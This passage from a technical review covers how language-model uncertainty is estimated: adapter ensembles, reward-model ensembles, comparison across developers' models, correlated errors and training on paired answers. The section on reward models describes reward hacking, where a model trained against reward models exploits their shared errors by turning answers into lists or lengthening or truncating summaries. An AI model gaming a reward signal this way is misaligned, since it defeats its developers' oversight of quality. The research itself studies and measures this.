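The system thus committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 89% to 98% according to the abstract, and 90.5% to 98.4% according to the detailed results. Averaging was within 1.7 points of the system's accuracy in every case and slightly more accurate in one. The information that averaging discards therefore made little difference to accuracy here. The rule's advantage is that it determines when to answer, and which alternatives to show, without a tuned threshold.

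However, how often the system commits depends partly on the number and variety of the adapters, much as it would depend on a threshold. Adding an adapter can never raise a lower probability or reduce an upper one, so on a fixed list of options it cannot make the system commit more often. When Manchingal and colleagues applied the rule to the first token of answers to CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, Llama's commitment rate fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five.

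They also replaced the supporting fact in the OpenBookQA questions with a wrong or altered one. The commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, and 89–96% of the committed answers were still correct. On CoQA, the free-text version committed on 31–48% of questions when given the right passage, and 91–96% of those answers were correct. When given the wrong passage, it committed on 4–8% of questions, and most of those answers were wrong.

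For Gemma, the next table gives each score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers and for detecting corrupted evidence. The last three rows use the same five adapters.

| Score | CoQA: wrong answer | CoQA: wrong passage | OpenBookQA: wrong answer | OpenBookQA: wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the base model | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy of 16 samples | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
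| Entropy of the averaged adapters | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Mutual information of the adapters | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Lower probability | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The adapters did better than repeated sampling throughout. Part of the gain in detecting wrong answers may come from fine-tuning, since the first two rows score the answers of a base model without adapters. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the copies, detected wrong passages well but was the weakest adapter score for finding wrong answers on CoQA. The lower probability did less well on the other base models, and with Qwen the averaged adapters detected corrupted passages better.

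Manchingal and colleagues did not train an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds, so it remains unclear how much the deliberately varied settings contributed and how much the resampling did.

### Evidence from reward models

The clearest experiments on inherited errors concern reward models. In RLHF, a language model is trained to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Developers train the reward model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The language model can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of improving its responses, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could guard against this if its members made different mistakes.

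Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement identifies those mistakes. They made copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all the weights on human comparisons of summaries. They trained each copy on a random half of the examples, with double weight. They then selected the comparisons on which the copies disagreed most for people to label next, but this worked no better than selecting at random.

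To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth, so that they could calculate the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three copies and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance even in the largest ensemble. The averaged predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model, but they did not test this.

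In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

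All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to score the chosen response highly, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Checking one reward model against another from the same pretraining run therefore missed many mistakes that a model from a different run exposed.

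They then compared ensembles of five on summarising Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave less than half the gain of varying the pretraining seed. These figures are for the largest models, and the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. PaLM-2, a judge without that training, also preferred the ensemble with different pretraining runs on this task. On a dialogue task, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant when used to choose among candidates.

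Ensemble members from different pretraining runs still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against the ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons. A model trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so averaging could not remove them. The members had different starting weights but the same design and fine-tuning data.

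### Newer work on shared weights

Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion with measurements showing that an ensemble's diversity falls as a power law when its members share more of their training before branching. Fine-tuned copies share all of pretraining, so they are at the low-diversity end of this curve. Disagreement between members also shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the error from limited model capacity. Ensembles of larger models should therefore capture a larger share of epistemic uncertainty, provided that their members are diverse.

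Some recent designs share even more of the model than LoRA ensembles do. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten scoring heads, each with 2,048 trainable weights, on one copy of Gemma-2B. All ten heads score a response from the same internal representation.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a model that predicts a robot's movements, where the members share 89% of their parameters. It argues that the spread of such members cannot express uncertainty that the shared part lacks. Fully separate members did better, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and at equal capacity the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from noise, so the experiment does not settle how much sharing worsens performance.

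Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by every judge on a panel cannot be detected from the judges' disagreement. Song showed the same for consistency checks. If all the judges give a response 8 out of 10, its quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every judge overrating it by 5.

They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. With $J$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

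$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In Afrin and Shihab's audit, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The judges came from three model families, so they were more varied than copies of one model. But the researchers had to measure the judges' errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all the others. The true equivalent may therefore be higher.

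Using several judges still helped. On grade-school maths problems, five judges together picked a correct solution about three percentage points more often than one judge, and they overstated the quality of the chosen solution less.

### What agreement among copies shows

When fine-tuned copies agree, the answer is robust to the seeds, data samples and settings that the developer varied. As with Bayesian adapters, this is useful mainly when the answer depends on the fine-tuning data. Agreement is only weak evidence that the knowledge the copies inherited is right.

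Manchingal and colleagues gave adapters trained on CoQA 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary instructions. Gemma's adapters committed on 97% of the harmful requests, always to a refusal, but on only 38% of the ordinary instructions. Training on CoQA's questions about passages does not teach a model to refuse, so the adapters' agreement almost certainly comes from the base model's safety training. A false belief from pretraining can survive in every copy in the same way.

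With Llama on ARC-Challenge, the system committed to an answer on 367 questions and got about 35 of them wrong, with all five adapters ranking the same wrong option first. The results do not establish whether those errors came from pretraining, the shared fine-tuning data or faulty answer keys.

The best evidence that agreement tracks knowledge comes from TriviaQA without a supporting passage, where answers must come largely from pretraining. The system committed to an answer on 24% to 46% of those questions, and 95% or 96% of those answers were right. When its best answer to every question was counted, only 56% to 77% were right. But the system commits only when every adapter gives the answer a high probability, so it also relies on the confidence that the adapters inherit from the base model. For Gemma, mutual information, which measures only disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.71 for detecting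 wrong answers, compared with 0.78 for the entropy of the averaged prediction and 0.83 for the lower probability. Much of the success therefore seems to come from inherited confidence, which is misleading when the base model is confidently wrong.

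## Comparing answers from separately trained models

Language models from different developers start from different random weights and learn from different but overlapping text. Comparing their answers can therefore expose an error that every fine-tuned copy of one model would inherit. It also avoids the main cost of a deep ensemble, because the developers have already paid for the training.

### Other developers' models as stand-ins

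Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues developed this approach in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They treat epistemic uncertainty as doubt about whether the chosen model is the right one for a prompt, and use a small group of existing models in place of the unknown true distribution of answers.

A suitable group of models has to cover a range of plausible answers without including near-copies. The models should also be about equally accurate, since the method gives them equal weight. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies was the easiest way to meet these requirements and worked better than more complex approaches. One alternative, adding noise to a single model's weights, sometimes helped, but less overall than using different models.

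### Calculating the gap

The method uses only the text of the answers, so it works with models whose weights and token probabilities are private. The user samples the same number of answers from each of $m$ models, including the reference model, whose answer the user wants to check. A separate network converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

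Let $S_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among the reference model's own answers. Let $S_{\text{all}}$ be the average similarity between its answers and those of all $m$ models, including itself. The three scores are

$$\text{aleatoric}=1-S_{\text{self}},\qquad \text{epistemic}=S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{all}},\qquad \text{total}=1-S_{\text{all}}$$

The epistemic term is the difference between the reference model's agreement with itself and its agreement with the group. The total is the sum of the other two scores, and $S_{\text{self}}$ cancels out of it. A user who wants only the total can therefore compare the reference model's answers with the group's, without calculating the two scores separately.

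Suppose five models each give two answers when asked what year a bridge opened. For simplicity, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same year and 0 otherwise.

| Reference model's answers | Other four models' answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912, 1912 | All say 1912 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1912, 1912 | Each repeats a different year | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1912, 1908 | All say 1912 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
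| 1912, 1908 | Each repeats a different year, none of them 1912 or 1908 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In the second row, no other model outputs 1912. The reference model's answer matches only itself, so $S_{\text{all}}$ is one fifth and the total is 0.8. Repeated sampling from the reference model alone would have shown no uncertainty. The first row's total of zero does not show whether 1912 is right or all five models make the same error.

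The epistemic term can be negative, so it is not a version of mutual information, which is always at least zero. If the reference model answers 1912 seven times out of ten and 1908 the other three, while the other models always answer 1912, the epistemic term is −0.10. It is negative because the other models favor the same answer with more confidence.

### Ten tasks and five models

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the scores on Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using each in turn as the reference model. The ten tasks covered question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. For each question, the aleatoric score used ten answers from the reference model, and the total score also used ten, two from each of the five models. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, marked answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with the accepted ones.

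The total had a higher average AUROC than the aleatoric score on every task. The table gives averages over the five reference models for six of the tasks.

| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
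| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The largest gain, 0.15, was on HotpotQA. Gains were also large on CoQA and translation, but the evidence for them is weak because each model got only three to nine of the 100 questions wrong on each task. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model got 29 to 42 of the 100 questions wrong.

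The epistemic term alone often performed poorly, with an AUROC close to 0.5 on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Comparing a strong model with other models could also lower its AUROC. For Llama, the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, AUROC on that dataset fell from 0.73 using only its own samples to 0.63 using total uncertainty.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's improved score was still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Newer models have since replaced both.

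Extra samples from one model did not make up the difference. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the reference model, while twenty answers from the reference model alone gave 0.71 to 0.84. The five-model score was higher for every reference model, as expected if repeated sampling cannot reveal uncertainty the model does not represent.

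When five models together generate as many answers as a single model, the extra time comes mostly from loading several models. On one GPU, the five models took 392 seconds, compared with 244 for the single model. With one GPU per model, the five took about 78 seconds.

### Why the signal is strongest when samples agree

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and divided the answers into three equal groups by aleatoric score. In the group with the lowest scores, where the reference model's samples agreed most, wrong answers had a clearly higher epistemic term than right ones. The difference was also clear among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, where confident errors occur. It was smaller in the other two groups.

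The formula helps explain this pattern. The reference model is one of the five models compared, so $S_{\text{all}}$ is at least one fifth of $S_{\text{self}}$, as long as no similarity is negative, and the epistemic term is at most $0.8\times S_{\text{self}}$. If the reference model's samples all agree, the term can reach 0.8, depending on the other models' answers. If the samples split evenly between two answers, it cannot exceed 0.4, as in the last row of the bridge example. A model with scattered answers also differs from the others whether or not its first answer is right, so the comparison adds less information to that from its own samples.

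This finding is a reason to consult other models even when the first one seems sure. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure, ModelSwitch, that consults a second model only when the first seems unsure. It samples one model several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. Otherwise, it samples a second model and takes a weighted vote. With GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a budget of 16 samples, ModelSwitch correctly answered 79.7% of the questions in MathBench, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.3% for voting with the better of the two models alone. Across six benchmarks, it also used 34% fewer samples than the budget allowed.

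ModelSwitch makes sense for choosing an answer. If two equally weighted models each give eight samples and ties go to the first model, eight identical answers from the first cannot be outvoted, so ModelSwitch can skip the second model without changing the result. But skipping it would miss a strong warning if the second model would have given a different answer all eight times. How much this matters depends on how often the first model makes confident errors, which were rare in the mathematics tests by Chen and Xun's group but common in Ding's tests on graduate science questions.

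### Questions with many correct answers

Disagreement between models is a weaker warning when several different answers are correct. If five models are asked to name a drug for type 2 diabetes, one may always answer metformin while the other four each give a different suitable drug. The scores then match those in the second row of the bridge example, although every model is right.

For each task, Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much the models overlapped in which questions they answered correctly. The epistemic term separated right from wrong answers better on tasks with more overlap, with a correlation of 0.72. It works best when correct models give the same answer and incorrect models make different mistakes. When the models get different questions right, a right answer from the reference model can look doubtful because the others are wrong.

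Different wording can have a similar effect. On GSM8K the models wrote out their reasoning, so two correct solutions may differ in style and in the order of steps. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA to this kind of variety. Misconceptions shared by the models could also explain the small gains on TruthfulQA.

### Do related questions fail together?

Comparing models might also reveal that some questions depend on the same fact. Suppose two questions depend on one obscure fact, and a model answers each correctly in 60% of its samples. Because the model's weights do not change between runs and each answer is an independent draw, it gets both right in $0.6\times0.6=36\%$ of runs, exactly as it would if the questions were unrelated. Now suppose that 60% of a varied set of models have learned the fact. Those models get both questions right and the others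 get both wrong, so the two results are correlated across models.

*Stochastic Sampling is Epistemically Shallow* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns of questions succeeding or failing together, comparing 100 runs of single models with one run each of 24 models. Repeated runs of any single model showed at most one pattern distinguishable from noise, while the 24 models showed four. Ali concluded that repeated sampling gives accurate uncertainty for each question separately, but that only a diverse ensemble reveals what a model does not know.

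Ali has since rewritten the paper as *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), and the new results no longer support the second half of that conclusion. The test starts from a table with one row per run or model, one column per question, and a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. It then computes the correlation between every pair of questions. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show how strongly questions move together in common patterns. If the questions were independent, all the eigenvalues would be 1 with unlimited runs. With a limited number, chance spreads them out to roughly

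$$\lambda_+=\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of runs}}}\right)^2$$

For 173 questions and 100 runs of Llama-3-8B, this limit is 5.36. The largest eigenvalue was 4.97, so no pattern stood out. The same was true in all twelve experiments with independent draws from one model. Patterns appeared only when every question in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. A shared seed gives the sampler the same random numbers for every question, which can favour one answer letter, such as B, throughout a run.

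The strongest pattern across the 24 models was general skill, with better models getting more questions right. The next strongest was a preference for certain answer letters. Llama-3.2-1B chose option A in 81% of its replies, which made it look skilled at questions whose correct answer was A. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Removing that model lowered the pattern's eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, a level that general skill and guessing could explain.

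Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. This left a marginal effect that depended mainly on two pairs of closely related models, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. These results do not rule out shared gaps in knowledge, because in simulations the test usually missed a second skill half as strong as general skill, and the single-model test often missed groups of nine related questions. But a cluster of questions that models get wrong together is not in itself evidence of missing knowledge.

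The comparison was more reliable for individual questions. Ali measured how well two scores predicted whether a model answered a multiple-choice MMLU question correctly. One was the agreement among 100 of the model's samples, and the other was whether two large models from other families gave the same answer.

| Model checked | AUROC, 100 own samples | AUROC, two large peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
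| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A model's own samples were informative in every case, though an AUROC of 0.65 indicates only modest accuracy. The two peers did better for four of the five models, and for Qwen they needed about 1/22 as much computation. The choice of peers mattered a great deal. Averaged over all possible pairs, the AUROC for Qwen was only 0.67, not significantly better than with its own samples.

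Large comparison models may help simply because they are right more often, so the comparison partly checks the reference model's answers against more accurate ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found some support for this on TriviaQA, where larger comparison models improved the total score more. But a comparison model less than half the size of the reference model also helped, and models of 7 to 9 billion weights improved the score for Qwen2.5-32B, so weaker models can also provide useful evidence about a stronger one.

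### Mistakes that different developers' models share

Comparing answers from separately trained models does not reveal a mistake that all of them make. Developers draw on much of the same public text and use similar designs and training methods. Ding found that confident errors recur across providers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably exceed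 the random rate.

Suppose a second model also fails on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the two models give the same answer in 60% of these shared failures, the second repeats $0.6\times0.6=36\%$ of the first model's errors. Comparing their answers would miss those errors but flag the other 64%, including errors that the first model repeats in every sample.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Different companies may also offer the same model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

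*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) directly compares repeated sampling from one model with sampling from different models, using rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two samples from the same model and 0.59 for samples from two different models. By the formula that Afrin and Shihab used for panels of judges, thirty estimates from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent estimates, and thirty from different models are equivalent to 1.65. Even an unlimited number of different models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1.7.

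Models can share an error without lacking the relevant facts. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate science questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. On one chemistry question, all four calculated an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models had followed the same convention about units, so comparing their answers did not reveal that the question called for a different one.

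## Training or prompting one network to report what it does not know

Consulting other models is one way to get predictions that can disagree. Another is to have one network predict several outcomes together. Unlike a forecast of a single outcome, a joint forecast of two can show the difference between chance and ignorance.

### Two tosses of the same coin

In the earlier example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time both get a forecast of 50% for a single toss. For two tosses of the same coin, the forecasts differ. A fair coin gives two heads with a probability of 0.25. For the other coin, the probability is

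$$\tfrac12(0.99)^2+\tfrac12(0.01)^2=0.4901$$

| Two tosses | Fair coin | Coin with a 99% or 1% chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 49.01% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0.99% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0.99% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 49.01% |

Each column is a joint prediction, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. In the last column, seeing one head raises the chance of a second from 50% to 0.4901/0.5, or about 98%. In the fair column, that chance stays at 50%.

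A network that predicts one toss at a time cannot produce the last column. Osband and colleagues note that such a network can only make a joint prediction by multiplying its separate predictions, which gives 25% for every combination with either coin. The usual loss does not penalise this, because it is 1 bit per toss for both coins. Over two tosses of the biased coin, however, the product has an average loss of 2 bits, compared with 1.14 for the last column. They also prove that a small loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions, whereas a model with a small loss on single outcomes can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

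### Training on pairs of real answers

Johnson and colleagues train a network to make joint predictions by giving it two independent answers to each question. The answers come from the process that the model should imitate, such as two people labelling the same image. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the pair. A language model can predict the first answer and then the second with the first in view:

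$$p(y_1,y_2\mid x)=p_1(y_1\mid x)\;p_2(y_2\mid y_1,x)$$

Johnson and colleagues compare this to an exam in which a student who does not know the answer can improve a guess by peeking at someone else's paper, but an expert gains nothing from peeking. They call the model's use of the first answer "cheating" and measure how much it changes the second prediction.

A network may treat a group of inputs alike, as with the biased coins, and ordinary calibration requires only that its prediction be right on average over the group. Second-order calibration also requires the model to give the correct covariance of the true probabilities within the group, that is, how they vary around their averages. Nobody observes these probabilities directly, but pairs reveal their variance. For any one input, the two answers are independent, so both are $y$ with probability $p(y)^2$. Averaging over the group gives

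$$\mathbb{E}[p(y)^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y)]\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}[p(y)]$$

The first term is how often both answers are $y$, and the second is the square of how often a single answer is $y$. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated at predicting pairs exactly when its single-answer predictions and the covariance computed from its pairs are second-order calibrated. For one answer, the variance is

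$$V(y\mid x)=p_1(y\mid x)\,\big[\,p_2(y\mid y,x)-p_1(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

For the biased coin, $V$ is 0.5 × (0.9802 − 0.5) = 0.2401. This equals 0.49², because the true probability of heads is 0.49 away from the forecast whichever way the coin is biased. For the fair coin, $V$ is zero. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) splits the total variance in the same way for yes-or-no outcomes. The biased coin's total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.2401 from ignorance and 0.0099 from chance.

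If the model is calibrated on pairs, $V$ equals the expected squared error of its probabilities, so the error exceeds $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases. Suppose such a model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of at most 0.0001. Then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within 4.5 percentage points of 50%.

For free text, where any particular wording may be improbable, Johnson and colleagues use a ratio instead:

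$$C(y\mid x)=\frac{p_1(y\mid x)}{p_2(y\mid y,x)}$$

For a calibrated model, $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if the model's probability for the answer is exact. If a system replies only when $C$ is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its replies will be ones that the true process would never produce.

The ratio adds little on a plain factual question. If there is only one right answer and the two people supplying answers know it, they always agree. A model that has learned this pattern repeats the first answer with certainty, so $p_2=1$ and $C$ equals the model's ordinary confidence. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence therefore still scores 99%. Pair training helps with questions that have several acceptable answers, because the model can learn when a spread of answers is harmless. But if both people share a misconception, the model can predict their answers perfectly and still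 be wrong about the fact.

The guarantees above require calibration on pairs, which a real model may lack. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct a miscalibrated model with a held-out set of pairs. Code the outcomes as 1 and 0, and let $q$ be the predicted probability and $p$ the true one. With a single outcome, the squared error $(y-q)^2$ averages $p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$, which mixes chance with the model's error. With two independent outcomes,

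$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-q)(y_2-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

Because the chance part cancels, a developer can use real pairs to measure the average error of any model's probabilities, including those of a model trained in the ordinary way.

### Tests on images and the digits of π

Johnson and colleagues tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The researchers also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with its actual squared error. The figures are summed over the classes and averaged over eight training runs.

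| Method | CIFAR-10H: predicted | CIFAR-10H: actual | Harder version: predicted | Harder version: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spread treated as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair training | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
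| Pair training, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that approximates a Gaussian process. The evidential network and the epinet are explained below. Pair training came closest to predicting its own error on both versions. The ensemble predicted the same error on both, although its actual error was nearly three times as high on the harder images. Pair training did not benefit from extra labels, because the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples. It sometimes overfit and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a small penalty.

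The language test used a small transformer with 19 million parameters. It learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" from pairs of randomly chosen true statements. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned them better, and it had not learned digit 2,506. Showing it the reply "That's spelled S E V E N" as a first answer raised the probability it gave to the same reply as a second answer from 0.2% to 2.4%, so $C$ was 0.09. For "That's an even number", the probability rose from 2.5% to 4.8%, and $C$ was 0.53. These scores are close to the chances of correctly guessing an unknown digit (one in ten) and whether it is even or odd (one in two).

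Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below $1-C$, as the theory predicts. Filtering by the score $C$ let the model give more replies with fewer false ones than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But some scores exceeded 1, which a calibrated model would never produce, and a few malformed first answers led to scores of 10,000 or more. They attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of texts, so they recommend rejecting replies whose score is far from 1 in either direction.

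### Why the model's own samples cannot supply the pairs

Pairs of answers sampled from the model can't replace pairs collected from people, though they would be much cheaper, because the model's samples are independent of each other. If an ordinary network gives the biased coin a 50% chance of heads, only 25% of its sampled pairs are two heads. A network trained on those pairs learns the fair column of the table, and its variance is $0.5\times(0.5-0.5)=0$. The same happens on every prompt, so a model trained to predict such pairs well would appear to have no ignorance about anything.

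In a real pair, both tosses come from the same coin, so the two outcomes match 98% of the time.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) points out that the teacher can supply as many answers per question as the developer wants. These answers can show the student where its distribution for a prompt differs from the teacher's, but they can't reveal errors in the teacher's distribution.

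### Putting an answer back into the prompt

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to get a joint prediction from an existing language model without paired training data. The user samples an answer, adds it to the prompt as one possible answer, and asks the question again. The new prompt has its own predictive distribution, so the limit on repeated samples from one prompt doesn't apply. The joint prediction is the probability of the first answer multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

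The method assumes that real answers to the question are independent of one another. If the model's second answer depends on its first, its joint prediction must therefore be wrong. Mutual information between the two answers measures this dependence. It equals the smallest KL divergence from the model's joint prediction to any prediction in which the answers are independent. The correct prediction is one of these, so mutual information is a lower bound on the model's error as measured by KL divergence.

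Suppose a model gives each of two possible years for a bridge's opening a probability of 50%, and naming either year in the prompt raises that year's probability to 90%. The mutual information between the year in the prompt and the model's answer is 0.53 bits. If the model is asked to name a princess in *Frozen* and answers Elsa 67% of the time whichever princess the prompt mentions, the mutual information is zero.

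A lower bound can reveal errors but cannot rule them out. For example, a model that gives the same wrong year whatever the prompt contains has zero mutual information. A high value can also mislead, because the error may be in how the model responds to the added text. The model may copy an answer from the prompt because users often supply correct information, or avoid it because a repeated question usually calls for something new. Johnson and colleagues train the second prediction on real pairs, which teaches the model how much one answer should affect another, but an ordinary language model has not had this training.

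### More than two answers per question

Pairs of outcomes determine the average and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but not the whole distribution. Suppose half the coins in one collection land heads 80% of the time and the other half land heads 20% of the time. In a second collection, 64% of the coins are fair, 18% have two heads and 18% have two tails. Both collections have an average chance of heads of 50%, with a variance of 0.09, so two tosses of a random coin from either give two heads 34% of the time. But the average entropy of a toss, which measures the part of the uncertainty due to chance, is 0.72 bits in the first collection and 0.64 in the second. Four tosses per coin can distinguish the collections, because four heads occur 20.6% of the time in the first and 22% in the second.

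Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to $k$ independent answers. Their predictor outputs a mixture, which is a weighted set of possible answer distributions. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a given mixture, the true distributions occur in proportion to the mixture's weights. The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture then equals the average true entropy over those inputs, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the true distributions from their mean. Both parts of the standard entropy split therefore correspond to quantities that anyone with enough repeated answers can check, without assuming that the model class contains the truth.

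With finite $k$, the predicted mixture can differ from the true one even if the model predicts sets of $k$ answers perfectly. With $\ell$ possible labels, this adds at most $\ell/(2\sqrt{k})$ to the distance between the two mixtures. Two answers are enough to measure uncertainty by variance, but entropy generally requires more. The number of possible combinations of answers, ignoring order, also grows quickly with $k$. With ten labels, there are 55 combinations of two answers and 92,378 combinations of ten.

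A developer can add higher-order calibration to a trained classifier. The procedure groups inputs that get similar predictions, collects $k$ answers per input for a sample from each group, and uses the observed proportions as the group's mixture. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each, then calibrated it on half of CIFAR-10H and tested it on the other half. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more answers per image, with a substantial gain beyond two. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people identified easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

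The guarantee applies to the average over a group, and this experiment had only 100 groups. An unusual image's mix of chance and ignorance can therefore differ greatly from its group's estimate. Collecting several answers is also impossible for some tasks. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, which happens only once.

*Can we trust our models?* defines a much weaker requirement with a similar name, "epistemic calibration", for yes-or-no outcomes. Among inputs given the same mixture, the share of positive outcomes must equal the mixture's mean. The test needs only one outcome per input, but it does not check whether the mixture's spread is right. Given a set of fair coins, a predictor could pass by describing a random half as certainly fair and each of the rest as equally likely to land heads 99% or 1% of the time.

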